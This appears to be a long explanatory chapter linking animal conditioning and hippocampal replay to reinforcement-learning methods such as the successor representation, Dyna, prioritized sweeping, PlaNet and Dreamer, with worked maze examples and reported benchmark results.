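"Conditioning" is also ambiguous. In *instrumental conditioning*, the consequences of an animal's actions change how often it performs them, which resembles Q-learning. In *classical conditioning*, as with Pavlov's dogs, the animal's actions need not affect what happens.

Godfrey-Smith calls animals that can learn by classical conditioning Humean creatures. The name comes from David Hume, who thought that ideas that occur together come to prompt each other. If such a creature bumps into a lever and food appears, it can learn to expect food the next time the lever moves. But this gives it no reason to press the lever again. To learn to press it, the creature would need some way for the good result to feed back on its behaviour.

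Classical conditioning can work with very simple machinery. Suppose that one neuron responds to food and triggers salivation through a second neuron, while a third responds to a bell. If the bell neuron is repeatedly active when the salivation neuron fires, the connection between them can strengthen until the bell is enough. Godfrey-Smith says that nothing so simple would do for instrumental conditioning. In the survey of invertebrate learning that he relies on, the animals known to learn instrumentally all learn classically as well, but many classical learners have no reported instrumental learning. (He is careful about the gaps, since nobody may have run the right experiment.)

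The simplest form of classical conditioning fits neither model-free nor model-based learning. The animal doesn't try out actions, so it isn't learning by trial and error as in Q-learning. Conditioning does track which events follow which, as a model does, but the link from bell to salivation contains no prediction that the animal could use to compare two actions.

Some classical conditioning involves more than a direct link between a signal and a response. Dolan and Dayan describe rats that had learned to avoid a signal for an unpleasantly salty taste. The first time they met the signal while short of salt, they were immediately attracted to it. The rats must have associated the signal with saltiness and valued it according to their current need. Dolan and Dayan say this could be a form of model-based prediction, though perhaps not the form that guides chosen actions.

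Godfrey-Smith gives another example, an experiment by Balleine and colleagues. Rats first drank a sweet mixture of orange and lime, then an unsweetened lime drink. Afterwards they preferred orange more strongly than rats whose lime drink had been sweet. The lime drink changed their preference for a flavour it didn't contain. This is conditioning by any textbook definition, but it also looks a good deal like inference.

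### The successor representation

Even an agent that passes the devaluation test need not run a single rollout. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* traces the reason to a formula by Peter Dayan, who published it in 1993. His *successor representation* splits a stored value into two parts. For each action in each state, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every later state, with distant visits counting for less. It stores the rewards separately. In a version with actions, which Menezes and colleagues use, the two parts combine like this:

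$$M(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbf{1}(s_{t+1}=s')\right] \qquad\qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s,a,s') \, R(s')$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the agent is in state *s′* at that step and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼 is the average over all possible outcomes. *R(s′)* is the reward in state *s′*.

In the maze, let each exit be a state with a reward of its own. If the agent turns left, it reaches the left corridor after one step, which counts as 1, and the left exit after two, which counts as 0.9. Its stored expectations at the start are:

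| Action at the start | Left corridor | Left exit | Right corridor | Right exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

With the original rewards, "left" is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. When the agent finds at the exit that the 4 has become a 1, it corrects that reward, and the value of "left" falls to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The agent then turns right on its first visit, as the agent with the model does.

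*Reward Bases* shows where the work of looking ahead has gone. Let *r* be the list of rewards in all states and *T* the table of probabilities for moving from one state to another under the agent's current policy. The values are then

$$V = r + \gamma T r + \gamma^2 T^2 r + \dots = (I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots)\, r = M r$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *r* unchanged. The bracket adds up all the future steps and contains no rewards, so the agent can store the sum once and reuse it. It doesn't even need a model to calculate the sum. As *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* points out, an agent can learn *M* in a model-free way, by correcting each expectation with the expectation at the next state. This is the same trick that Q-learning uses for values.

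The stored sum is a weakness when the route changes. Suppose the rewards are 4 and 2 again, but the left corridor now leads to the exit worth 2 and the right corridor to the exit worth 4. The agents discover this inside the corridors, without starting from the fork. The agent with the model updates two of its entries, computes 1.8 for "left" and 3.6 for "right", and turns right. The agent with the successor representation still expects "left" to lead to the exit worth 4, so it turns left. It has to walk from the start again before that expectation changes.

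Experiments with people use the same contrast. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task in which participants first see two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. They then see the sequences again from the second stimulus onward, with either the two rewards or the two final stimuli swapped. Finally, they choose between the two starting stimuli. Researchers traditionally took success after either swap as a sign of model-based learning, but a learner using the successor representation can also succeed when the rewards are swapped, though not when the final stimuli are.

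According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, Ida Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found that people had difficulty when transitions changed, or when a change called for a different policy. That fits the successor representation, but other explanations are possible. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* compares the choices of people, including 130 low-risk drinkers, with those of several simulated learners. One of these is model-based but learns about new rewards faster than about new transitions, so it could also be slow to adapt when transitions change.

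The successor representation can also account for latent learning. Menezes and colleagues gave a simulated agent 50 trials without reward, either in an open grid or in a maze with 14 junctions like Tolman's, followed by 50 trials with a reward at the goal. It learned to reach the goal faster than an agent that had not explored. Exploration that ended at the future goal helped most, as it did for Karn and Munn's rats, because the agent's stored expectations depend on how it moved while learning them. The simulation shows that neither latent learning nor its dependence on the kind of exploration requires an animal to try out routes in its head, though it doesn't show that rats store such expectations.

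### From a changed choice to a simulated trial

When an animal changes its behavior after an outcome loses value, its choice must depend in some way on the outcome's current value. This rules out an explanation based only on stored ratings like those of the Q-learning agent. An agent that uses the successor representation also passes this test, but it is hard to judge under condition 2, which requires a score based on predicted consequences. Its score does depend on a prediction of where each turn leads, but the agent learned that prediction earlier, during real trials, and never follows a path step by step when it chooses.

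A model-based learner needn't do so either. The one that Daw and colleagues fitted to their players calculates weighted sums, like the 0.63 and 0.67 above, without playing out separate possible futures. Dolan and Dayan add that a planner can search a tree of future states backward from the outcomes as well as forward from the present.

Better evidence for simulated trials comes from brain activity recorded during the choice. At a junction, rats sometimes hesitate and look back and forth between the paths. Rats that do this more tend to learn better, and the behaviour becomes rarer as they learn. The hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, contains *place cells*, each active when the rat is in a particular place. While the rat is at a junction, the cells for places ahead of it can become active in sequence along the paths it might take, and these sequences correlate with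 the path it chooses.

Wunderlich and colleagues scanned the brains of volunteers working through a tree of choices three steps deep. At the first choice, activity in the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, tracked the values of both the best path and its alternative. By the last choice, it no longer tracked the value of the rejected branch. Dolan and Dayan regard this as the pattern a forward search would produce.

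The sweeps are closer to a simulated trial than the caudate activity is, because they follow the places along a path in order, whereas a brain could calculate two values in many ways. But a rat that imagined both paths would still have to score them and use the scores to choose between them. If it did, the sweeps should correlate with its choice, but they could also correlate if the rat had already picked a path and was only anticipating the walk.

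## Dyna: learning from simulated single steps

In a 1991 paper on Dyna, Richard Sutton described planning as "trying things in your head". He cited Craik's *The Nature of Explanation* and Dennett's essay on the law of effect, so Dyna's link to the Popperian picture is more than a resemblance. Sutton started with a program that learns by trial and error and added a learned model for it to practise on, much as Dennett gave Skinnerian creatures an inner environment.

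### The algorithm

A Dyna agent repeats the following cycle for as long as it runs:

1. Observe the current state and choose an action, usually the one with the highest stored value.
2. Carry out the action and observe the reward and the next state.
3. Apply the learning rule to this real step.
4. Record in the model what the action led to.
5. Repeat K times: pick a state and an action, get the predicted reward and next state from the model, and apply the same learning rule to them.

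The version called *Dyna-Q* uses Q-learning as its learning rule. Without steps 4 and 5, it would be ordinary Q-learning. K is the number of simulated steps the agent takes for every real one.

Each repetition in step 5 is a simulated trial of a single action. As Sutton explained in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, the agent never considers whole sequences of actions, because an uncertain world allows far too many of them. Distant consequences can still affect its choices, because each estimate draws on the estimate for the next state, and repeated updates can carry their effects back to the agent's current state. Sutton called this *relaxation planning* and noted that a series of these shallow searches eventually gives the same result as a single deep one.

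### One simulated step in the maze

Suppose the reward at the left exit of the two-exit maze drops from 4 to 1 for a Dyna-Q agent, as it did for the earlier agents. Let α be 1 to keep the arithmetic short.

The experimenter puts the agent in the left corridor, and it walks out. This real step lowers the agent's estimate for walking on from 4 to 1 and changes one entry in its model. As with the plain Q-learning agent, the estimate for "left" at the start is still 3.6, compared with 1.8 for "right".

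The agent now takes a simulated step and happens to pick the start as the state and "left" as the action. The model returns the left corridor and a reward of 0. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the estimate for "left" falls from 3.6 to 0.9. When the agent next stands at the start, it will turn right. The plain Q-learning agent makes the same correction with the same formula, but only after it has actually turned left once more.

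This works only if the agent picks that step. The model has four entries, and simulating any of the other three changes nothing, because their estimates already match their targets. If the agent picks uniformly at random, it has a 25% chance of correcting the mistake with one simulated step, 76% with five and 94% with ten. If it never picks that step, it returns to the start with 3.6 still in its table and turns left.

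### Choosing which steps to simulate

*Search control* is the part of a Dyna agent that picks the states and actions for its simulated steps. Random picking is the simplest method, but it becomes very wasteful in larger problems. For example, suppose the reward at the end of a twenty-step path with no side turnings has just changed, and the agent has corrected its estimate for the last step by taking it. The agent must correct the other nineteen estimates in order, from the end back to the beginning, because simulating a step too early only copies an out-of-date estimate. At any moment just one of the twenty steps is worth simulating, and a random pick takes twenty attempts on average to find it. The whole correction therefore takes about 19 × 20 = 380 simulated steps, compared with 19 for an agent that works backward from the end.

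*Prioritized sweeping* is a form of search control that works backward in this way. When an estimate changes, the agent looks up which steps lead into the state concerned. It calculates how much each of their estimates would change:

$$P = \bigl| r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \bigr|$$

If the change is larger than a small threshold, the agent adds the step to a queue, with the largest changes at the front. The agent simulates the step at the front, then looks up which steps lead into that step's state and checks them the same way. It repeats this until the queue is empty or time runs out.

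In the two-exit maze, the only step that leads into the left corridor is the left turn at the start. Its estimate would change by |0.9 − 3.6| = 2.7, so the agent simulates it immediately. No step leads into the start, so the queue is then empty and the agent needs no more simulated steps.

### How many real trials Dyna saves

A standard textbook experiment tests Dyna-Q in a maze with 47 squares, with a reward of 1 at the goal and none elsewhere. The shortest route takes 14 steps. On its first trip, the agent wanders for about 1,700 real steps, regardless of how many simulated steps it takes. Until it reaches the goal, all its estimates and all the rewards in its model are 0, so simulated steps don't change the estimates.

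After that trip, the agents differ greatly. An agent with no simulated steps needs about 25 trips to perform close to optimally. With 5 simulated steps per real step it needs about five, and with 50 it needs three. Halfway through its second trip, the agent without simulation has learned just one useful step, the last one before the goal. At the same point, the agent with 50 simulated steps is still wandering near the start but has worked out what to do in much of the maze.

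These figures are averages over 30 repetitions, and the experimenters tuned the learning settings to suit the agent that didn't simulate. But a model-free method that passed rewards back over several steps at once would have been a stronger competitor.

Sutton's original experiment used the same kind of maze with 0, 10 and 100 simulated steps per real step. With 100 simulated steps, his first system, which stored its policy separately from its values, had generally found the shortest path by the fourth trip. He acknowledged that the test was limited because the maze was small enough to explore completely and the system always had access to its exact position.

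Dyna saves real steps by doing more computing. On a larger grid with 3,277 states, three methods needed the following numbers of real steps and updates before their behaviour settled:

| Method | Real steps | Updates to stored values |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 531,000 | 531,000 |
| Dyna with random search control | 62,000 | 3,055,000 |
| Prioritized sweeping | 28,000 | 1,010,000 |

Dyna took less than an eighth as many real steps as Q-learning but almost six times as many updates. Prioritized sweeping took less than half as many real steps as Dyna and a third as many updates. Using more updates to save real steps makes sense for a robot, which can wear out or be damaged in a fall. In a fast computer game, where real steps take almost no time, plain Q-learning may be the better choice because it needs the fewest updates.

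### Dyna and the five conditions

A Dyna agent plans in the background, and when it has to act, it only looks up its stored values. This complicates the comparison with a Popperian creature.

The effect is clearest in condition 4, sparing. The agent that simulated the left turn no longer makes it, so the simulation spared it a bad real trial. But the agent that happened to simulate other steps still goes left, because Dyna doesn't check an action at the moment of choice. Its model already contains the facts that left leads to the left corridor and that the exit there now gives a reward of 1. A decision-time planner with the same model would go right, as would Winfield's robot if its standard ruled out the poorer exit.

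A simulated step meets condition 2 because the new score for "left" comes from a predicted reward and a predicted next state, although everything beyond that state comes from a stored estimate. When the agent later reaches the start, it compares two stored scores, 0.9 and 1.8. It therefore meets condition 2 only while it simulates, and condition 3 allows for the delay between simulating and choosing.

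Dyna fits condition 1, candidates, less closely than it first appears. Given enough time, random search control covers both actions, but Dyna doesn't require the agent to simulate them together. The agent may simulate "left" many times before it simulates "right", so it often compares a recent score with an old one.

Dyna meets condition 5 better than Winfield's robot does because it builds its model from its own real steps. Programmers still supply the learning rule and the search control, and a designer sets the rewards.

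There is a further restriction in simple versions of Dyna that keep their model in a table. The table records what happened the last time the agent took each action in each state, so the agent can simulate only actions that it has already tried there. A plan can fail in simulation only if the agent has already carried out every one of its steps. (Sutton's version with an exploration bonus also simulates untried actions, but it assumes that they earn nothing and leave the agent where it is.)

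Simulation can combine experiences in new ways. The agent in the maze had turned left when the exit still gave a reward of 4, and it discovered the reward of 1 after the experimenter had put the agent in the corridor. Simulation joined these two experiences and gave the correct value for turning left and then receiving 1, which the agent had never done. In a larger maze, simulation could join the first half of one walk to the second half of another and find a route better than either.

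### Replay in the hippocampus

A simulated step from such a table is very similar to a memory, and neuroscientists have compared it with neural activity in rats. When a rat runs through a maze, its place cells fire in the order it passes their locations. Later, while the rat sleeps or pauses, the same cells can fire again in a similar order, which is called *hippocampal replay*. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* notes that a replay lasts tens to hundreds of milliseconds, whereas the run took seconds. Replay can follow the path forward or backward, and it often happens while the rat is eating a reward and has no choice to make.

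Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed an explanation in 2018 of which memories the brain should replay and when. *Exploring replay* describes it as a synthesis of Dyna and prioritized sweeping. Each replayed memory updates one stored value, as a simulated step does in Dyna, and its priority is the product of two quantities, *gain* and *need*. Gain is the extra reward that the agent can expect after visiting a state because the update has changed what it does there:

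$$\text{Gain}(s,a) = \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{new}}(a' \mid s)\, Q_{\text{new}}(s,a') - \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{old}}(a' \mid s)\, Q_{\text{new}}(s,a')$$

Here π(a′ | s) is the probability of choosing action *a′* in state *s*, and "old" and "new" mean before and after the update. In the two-exit maze, the old policy goes left and the new policy goes right. Under the new estimates, going left is worth 0.9 and going right is worth 1.8, so replaying the left turn has a gain of 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9.

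Suppose instead that the reward at the left exit stayed at 4 and the reward at the right exit rose from 2 to 3. Updating "right" would raise its value from 1.8 to 2.7, still below the 3.6 for "left". The gain would be 0 for an agent that always takes the highest-valued action. Prioritized sweeping would still queue the update, because the estimate would change by 0.9. Mattar and Daw's rule would skip it, because the agent's behavior would not change.

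Need is the expected number of times the agent will visit the state, with later visits counting for less. This is essentially what the successor representation stores. A correction to a value in a maze that the agent will never enter again has no need, however large its gain.

Gain and need favour different kinds of replay. An unexpected reward creates gain just behind the animal, because the values of the steps that led to the reward are now wrong. Once the last step's value is corrected, the step before it has the most gain, so the replay runs backward. Before a run, need is highest for the places just ahead, so the replay tends to run forward. In Mattar and Daw's simulations of a straight track, most forward replays came before a run and most backward replays came after it, as in recordings from rats. Their simulated agent also learned faster than agents that replayed memories at random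 or not at all.

But forward replay required a change to Dyna. If an agent updates single steps in forward order, each update comes too early to benefit from the next one, and little information travels back. Mattar and Daw therefore allowed a replay to extend by another step and update every action along the path so far. Their theory also doesn't explain how a brain finds the most valuable memory, because an agent can calculate the exact gain of an update only if it already knows what the update would do.

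### Evidence that replay guides behaviour

Rats sometimes replay the path they are about to take, and they have replayed a place they were about to avoid, where they had earlier received a shock. Both findings suggest planning. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, argue that such experiments often gave rats too few alternatives. If a rat keeps running to the same few rewarded places, researchers can't tell whether it is remembering the last reward or planning how to get the next one.

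They trained four rats in a maze with eight arms, only one of which delivered a large reward at any time. After 4 to 15 rewards, the goal moved to another arm without warning, and the rat had to search for it. On each trial, the rat had to wait in the centre for 2 to 20 seconds before choosing an arm, which gave it plenty of time to plan. The researchers recorded activity in the hippocampus and worked out which places the rat was replaying.

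A rat was neither more nor less likely to visit an arm that it had just replayed. Replay favoured arms that had reliably delivered rewards in the past, including those that no longer did, and places that the rat hadn't visited recently. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay helps to store and maintain memories.

This is stronger evidence against decision-time planning than against Dyna, whose simulated steps need not concern the next choice. It is harder to reconcile with Mattar and Daw's theory, in which need should be highest for the arm the rat is about to visit, and repeatedly replaying an arm that no longer gives reward should have no gain once the rat has learned to stay away. The theory could be extended to allow for an old goal being rewarded again later, which could make up-to-date values for it useful, but the extension would have to predict which old goals rats replay and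 how often.

An experiment in which rats learned to avoid arms where they were shocked also offers little support for planning. According to *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, most replays happened at the main reward site between trials, and only two of the four rats had any just before the choice arms. One of these rats twice replayed a path up a shock arm and then chose the safe arm. The other twice replayed a shock arm and then the safe arm, which looks like deliberation, but it had no free choice on those trials.

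Simpler rules can also produce much of the replay that researchers observe. The model in Diekmann and colleagues (2023), *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, selects memories by their strength and their similarity to the last one replayed, while discouraging immediate repetition. It doesn't calculate future reward, yet it can produce sequences that the animal has never experienced. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* likewise explains existing findings without assuming that replay improves behaviour, though it allows that other parts of the brain might sometimes use the replayed material to make decisions. So a rat that replays a new combination of old steps, as a Dyna agent can, may not be using it to evaluate anything.

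*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* argues that replay supports planning, but a different kind from Dyna's. Its artificial network can pause to simulate a series of actions before it moves, and replays recorded from rats in a similar maze closely resembled these rollouts. The network uses a rollout to make its current decision, through fast changes in its activity, whereas Dyna makes lasting changes to stored values. If rats do both, a single recorded replay could serve either purpose.

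People seem to use replay in more than one way. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After learning the result, when no action was imminent, they replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past. The replay before the choice fits decision-time planning, and the later replay resembles the memory maintenance that Gillespie and colleagues describe in rats.

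*Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* describes the human experiment closest to Dyna. Participants learned which first choice led to which second stage, and at a separate time they learned that the rewards in the second stage had changed. To improve their first choice, they had to combine the two memories, as the maze agent did when it simulated a left turn. The researchers found signs that participants' brains reactivated the first stage offline, and they linked this to replanning. Their scanner was too slow to show whether the memories came back in sequence, so the result is consistent with a chain of simulated steps but doesn't confirm that one occurred.

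## PlaNet and Dreamer: a learned model used to choose actions or to train a policy

A table of remembered steps works for a small maze, but not for an agent that sees through a camera, because such an agent almost never receives the same image twice. Danijar Hafner and his co-workers developed two agents, PlaNet and Dreamer, that replace the table with neural networks, which can predict what follows an action in a situation the agent has not met before. Both agents learn the same kind of model, but PlaNet uses it to plan at decision time, while Dreamer uses it in the background to train a policy that then acts without looking ahead.

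### The model that both agents learn

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced PlaNet in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* and tested it on six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. The agent sees only small camera images. In one task, it has to swing up a pole attached to a cart, and if the cart rolls out of view, the agent has to remember where it went.

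The model therefore keeps a latent state with two parts. The first, *h*, is a memory that a recurrent neural network updates at every step from its own previous contents. The second, *z*, describes the present situation. The model draws *z* at random from a probability distribution, because the images leave some things uncertain. The model has five main parts, given here in the notation that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, used for the third version of Dreamer:

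$$\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:} \quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
\text{estimate, with the image:} \quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \\
\text{guess, without the image:} \quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t) \\
\text{predicted reward:} \quad & \hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t) \\
\text{reconstructed image:} \quad & \hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}$$

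Here *x* is the camera image, *a* the action and *r* the reward, and the symbol ~ means "drawn from". While the agent acts, it uses each new image to estimate the current state. A rollout has no camera images, so the model predicts the state instead, feeds that prediction back into the memory along with the next action, and repeats. It doesn't need to generate images to do this.

The agent trains the model on stored sequences of real images, actions and rewards. For each step, training reduces the sum

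$$-\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) \; - \; \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) \; + \; \mathrm{KL}\bigl[\, q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t) \,\bigr]$$

The first two terms are small when the model can reproduce the real image and reward from the latent state, so training forces the latent state to contain information about both. The third term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimate, made with the image, and the guess, made without it. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is 0 if they are the same.

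Suppose one part of *z* has two possible values, "cart on the left" and "cart on the right". (Real latent states don't come with readable labels.) Before seeing the image, the model guesses a probability of 50% for each. After seeing it, the model gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If training moves the guess to 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to 0.04. Reducing the divergence teaches the model to predict its next latent state before it sees the next image.

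Training can also reduce the gap by moving the estimate towards the guess. That makes latent states easier to predict, but it may discard details of the image that matter. The third version of Dreamer therefore gives this change a tenth of the weight it gives to moving the guess towards the estimate.

PlaNet did best with both parts of the latent state. In tests, an agent whose model had only the memory didn't learn the tasks, and one whose model had only the random part did worse than the full version. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the random part helps because the tasks look partly random to an agent that can't see everything, or because the noise favours plans with a margin of safety. The full model could predict images of a running cheetah accurately for 50 steps. Small networks could also recover the true positions and velocities from its latent states, although the model hadn't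 been given that information.

The reconstructed images are used only in training, but training relies heavily on them. Hafner and colleagues blocked the learning signal from images and, separately, the signal from rewards and values, and found that Dreamer depended mostly on the image signal. Its model learns mainly by predicting what the agent will see, and much less by predicting rewards and values.

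### PlaNet: ten thousand candidates for one action

PlaNet has no policy network and no stored values. To choose an action, it searches with the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Draw 1,000 candidate sequences of 12 actions from a normal distribution, which has a separate mean and spread for each of the 12 actions.
2. Roll out each sequence in the model from the current latent state and add up the predicted rewards.
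3. Keep the 100 sequences with the highest totals and recalculate the means and spreads from them.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new distribution. After ten rounds, carry out the mean of the first action.

As a much smaller example of this search, suppose each candidate is a single number and the model scores it as minus its squared distance to 3. The planner gets only the scores, not the formula behind them.

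| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| −1 | −16 |
| 0 | −9 |
| 1 | −4 |
| 2 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 |

The best two of the five candidates are 2 and 4, so the planner centres the next round on their mean, 3. The search has found 3 even though it was not one of the candidates.

Averaging can also fail when steering left and steering right both avoid an obstacle, because the mean of survivors from each side leads straight into it. The planner can fix this in further rounds by settling on one side, since it scores new candidates near the mean and drops those that hit the obstacle.

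After carrying out one action, PlaNet takes in the next image, discards its plan and searches again. Engineers call this *model-predictive control*. It lets the agent correct its course when the model's predictions are wrong. It also takes a lot of computation, since PlaNet simulates 10 rounds of 1,000 sequences with 12 actions each, or 120,000 steps, to choose each action.

This is the most literal version of Dennett's generate-and-test among the five agents. The distribution generates candidates and the model tests them. The distribution also improves from round to round before the agent has moved, so later candidates are better than the first ones.

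Hafner and colleagues compared PlaNet with D4PG, a strong model-free agent that also learned from images. They then ran PlaNet's planner with the true simulator in place of the learned model. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the highest possible score was 1,000.

| Task | PlaNet, 1,000 episodes | D4PG, 100,000 episodes | Same planner, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 821 | 862 | 850 |
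| Reach a target | 832 | 967 | 964 |
| Run (cheetah) | 662 | 524 | 656 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 700 | 985 | 825 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 930 | 980 | 993 |
| Walk | 951 | 968 | 994 |

PlaNet came close to D4PG on most tasks with a hundredth of the real experience. The last column helps explain where it fell short. In the reaching task, the planner scored 132 points more with the true simulator, so errors in the learned model probably caused most of PlaNet's shortfall there. For the cheetah, the true simulator made no real difference, so the limit was the planner itself. With the true simulator, the cheetah's score ranged from 132 to 837 depending on the planner's settings. Plans of six actions were too short, and much longer plans also did worse because there were too many possible sequences to search.

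PlaNet learns its model from real trials, and they can't all be random. The agent begins with five episodes of random actions, then keeps adding episodes in which it plans with the partly trained model and adds some noise to its actions. When it learned from random actions only, it did worse on every task and failed on the pole, finger and walking tasks. Random actions rarely get a figure onto its feet, so they provide little data about walking.

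### Dreamer: practising in the model

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) kept PlaNet's model and added two networks. The *actor* is a policy that picks an action for each latent state. The *critic* estimates the value of a latent state, assuming the actor keeps choosing the actions.

Dreamer alternates between training the model on stored experience, training the actor and critic on model rollouts, and letting the actor collect more real experience. Each rollout starts from a latent state that the agent actually reached. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state and reward, and this repeats for 15 steps. The Dreamer paper calls these rollouts "imagined trajectories".

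Fifteen steps are too few to show whether an early action pays off much later, so the critic has to estimate the rest. Dreamer could use the critic's value right after the first step, but an untrained critic may be badly wrong. It could wait until the end of the rollout, but then the result depends on a long chain of random predictions. The *λ-return* mixes the possibilities:

$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma \bigl( (1-\lambda)\, v_{t+1} + \lambda\, R^\lambda_{t+1} \bigr)$$

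Here *r*ₜ is the reward for the step and *v*ₜ₊₁ is the critic's value for the state the step leads to. At the end of the rollout, the critic's value replaces the next return. The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much the calculation relies on later steps.

Take a rollout of two steps with rewards of 0 and then 1. The critic gives a value of 2 to the state after the first step and 4 to the state after the second. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the calculation runs backward from the end:

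$$\begin{aligned}
\text{second step:} \quad & 1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6 \\
\text{first step:} \quad & 0 + 0.9 \times (0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 4.6) = 2.97
\end{aligned}$$

With λ = 0, the first result would be 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, based only on the next state's value, as in Dyna's updates. With λ = 1, it would be 0.9 × 4.6 = 4.14. The critic learns to predict these returns, so its value for the starting state moves towards 2.97.

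There are two main ways to improve the actor with the same rollouts. The 2019 version passes *gradients through the model*. Every part of the rollout is a neural network, so the computer can calculate how a slight change in an action would change the predicted states, rewards and values that follow. Suppose the model again scores an action by minus its squared distance to 3, and the actor currently chooses 1. The slope of the score there is 4, so a larger number would score better. A step of 0.25 times the slope moves the actor's choice to 2, an improvement found without trying any other action.

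The third version instead uses a *policy gradient*, which needs only the results of the actions that the actor tried. It compares each return with the critic's value for the state and changes the actor in proportion to

$$\bigl(R^\lambda_t - v(s_t)\bigr)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The second factor is the direction of change that makes the chosen action more probable. If the critic predicted 2.5 from the starting state, the return of 2.97 is higher, so the actor becomes more likely to choose that action there. If the critic predicted 3.5, the actor becomes less likely to choose it. This method is noisier, because a good result may be luck, but it works equally well whether the action is a choice between separate buttons or a continuous force. It also closely resembles the inner environment in Dennett's 1974 essay, because in both, predicted effects strengthen or weaken a behaviour.

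In Dreamer's 2019 settings, each training update starts 15-step simulated rollouts from 2,500 stored states, and the agent makes 100 updates for every episode of 500 real decisions. This gives 7,500 simulated steps per real decision, far more than in Sutton's experiments with Dyna but a sixteenth of what PlaNet uses. Dreamer uses its trials to improve a policy that it keeps, whereas PlaNet discards its plans and must search again even after its model has finished learning.

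On 20 control tasks, Dreamer reached an average score of 823 after 5 million steps, compared with 332 for PlaNet. D4PG needed 100 million steps to reach 786. Training took about 3 hours per million steps for Dreamer and 11 for PlaNet.

Dreamer and PlaNet differ in more than when they plan, so Dreamer's advantage isn't clear evidence for background planning. PlaNet has no critic and ignores everything beyond the end of its plan. When Hafner and colleagues removed Dreamer's critic, its actor had the same limitation and succeeded only on tasks such as walking, where quick reactions are enough. They also held each action for two steps on every task, whereas the original PlaNet held it for up to eight, depending on the task. A plan with the same number of actions therefore covered less time.

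### From Atari to Minecraft

DreamerV2 applied the method to Atari games. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that DreamerV2's main change was to represent the latent state with categorical variables instead of continuous ones.

DreamerV3 aimed for one set of settings that would work everywhere. This is difficult because a reward of 1 may be large in one game and tiny in another. The agent therefore learns to predict a compressed version of each reward or return:

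$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\, \ln(|x| + 1)$$

This turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9, and treats negative numbers the same way. The agent also scales down large returns before it updates the actor, so that the size of the rewards doesn't affect how much it explores.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the version published in *Nature*, report that DreamerV3 outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. The 2023 version gives the amount of real experience for each group of tasks:

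| Tasks | Real experience | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | 200 million frames | Better than MuZero, with much less computing |
| 16 games with randomized levels | 50 million frames | Equal to PPG, a method tuned for them |
| 30 tasks in 3D environments | 100 million frames | Better than two agents trained for 1 billion steps |
| 26 Atari games, short training | 400,000 frames, about 2 hours | Better than all but EfficientZero |
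| 20 control tasks from images | 1 million steps | Better than two methods specialized for images |
| Minecraft | 100 million steps | Every trained agent found a diamond |

EfficientZero, the exception in the short Atari test, searches a tree of possible actions at decision time. Hafner and colleagues point out that it also restarted levels early during training, so the methods being compared didn't train under the same conditions.

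The Minecraft result attracted the most attention. To get a diamond, a player must obtain 12 items in sequence, including an iron pickaxe, in a world that is different every time. Earlier agents had needed recordings of human players or a specially designed series of easier tasks. DreamerV3 needed neither, and trained for nine days on one graphics processor. It still needed 100 million steps in the real game, which is about 58 days of continuous play, with an episode ending whenever the player died. Every trained agent found at least one diamond, but the result doesn't show that it could do so every time. The researchers also made blocks easier to break, because an actor that picks its actions partly at random would rarely hold a key down long enough.

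Larger versions of DreamerV3 scored higher and needed less real experience, as did versions that made more training updates per real step. As in Dyna, the extra updates use more computation to reduce the amount of real experience needed.

Dreamer 4 learns to play Minecraft from recorded play, without interacting with the game. It trains a model with 2 billion parameters on the recordings, then trains its actor inside that model. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded experience. It substantially outperformed OpenAI's earlier agent VPT while using a hundredth of the data. It also did better than agents that only imitated the recordings, so training inside the model provided a benefit beyond imitation.

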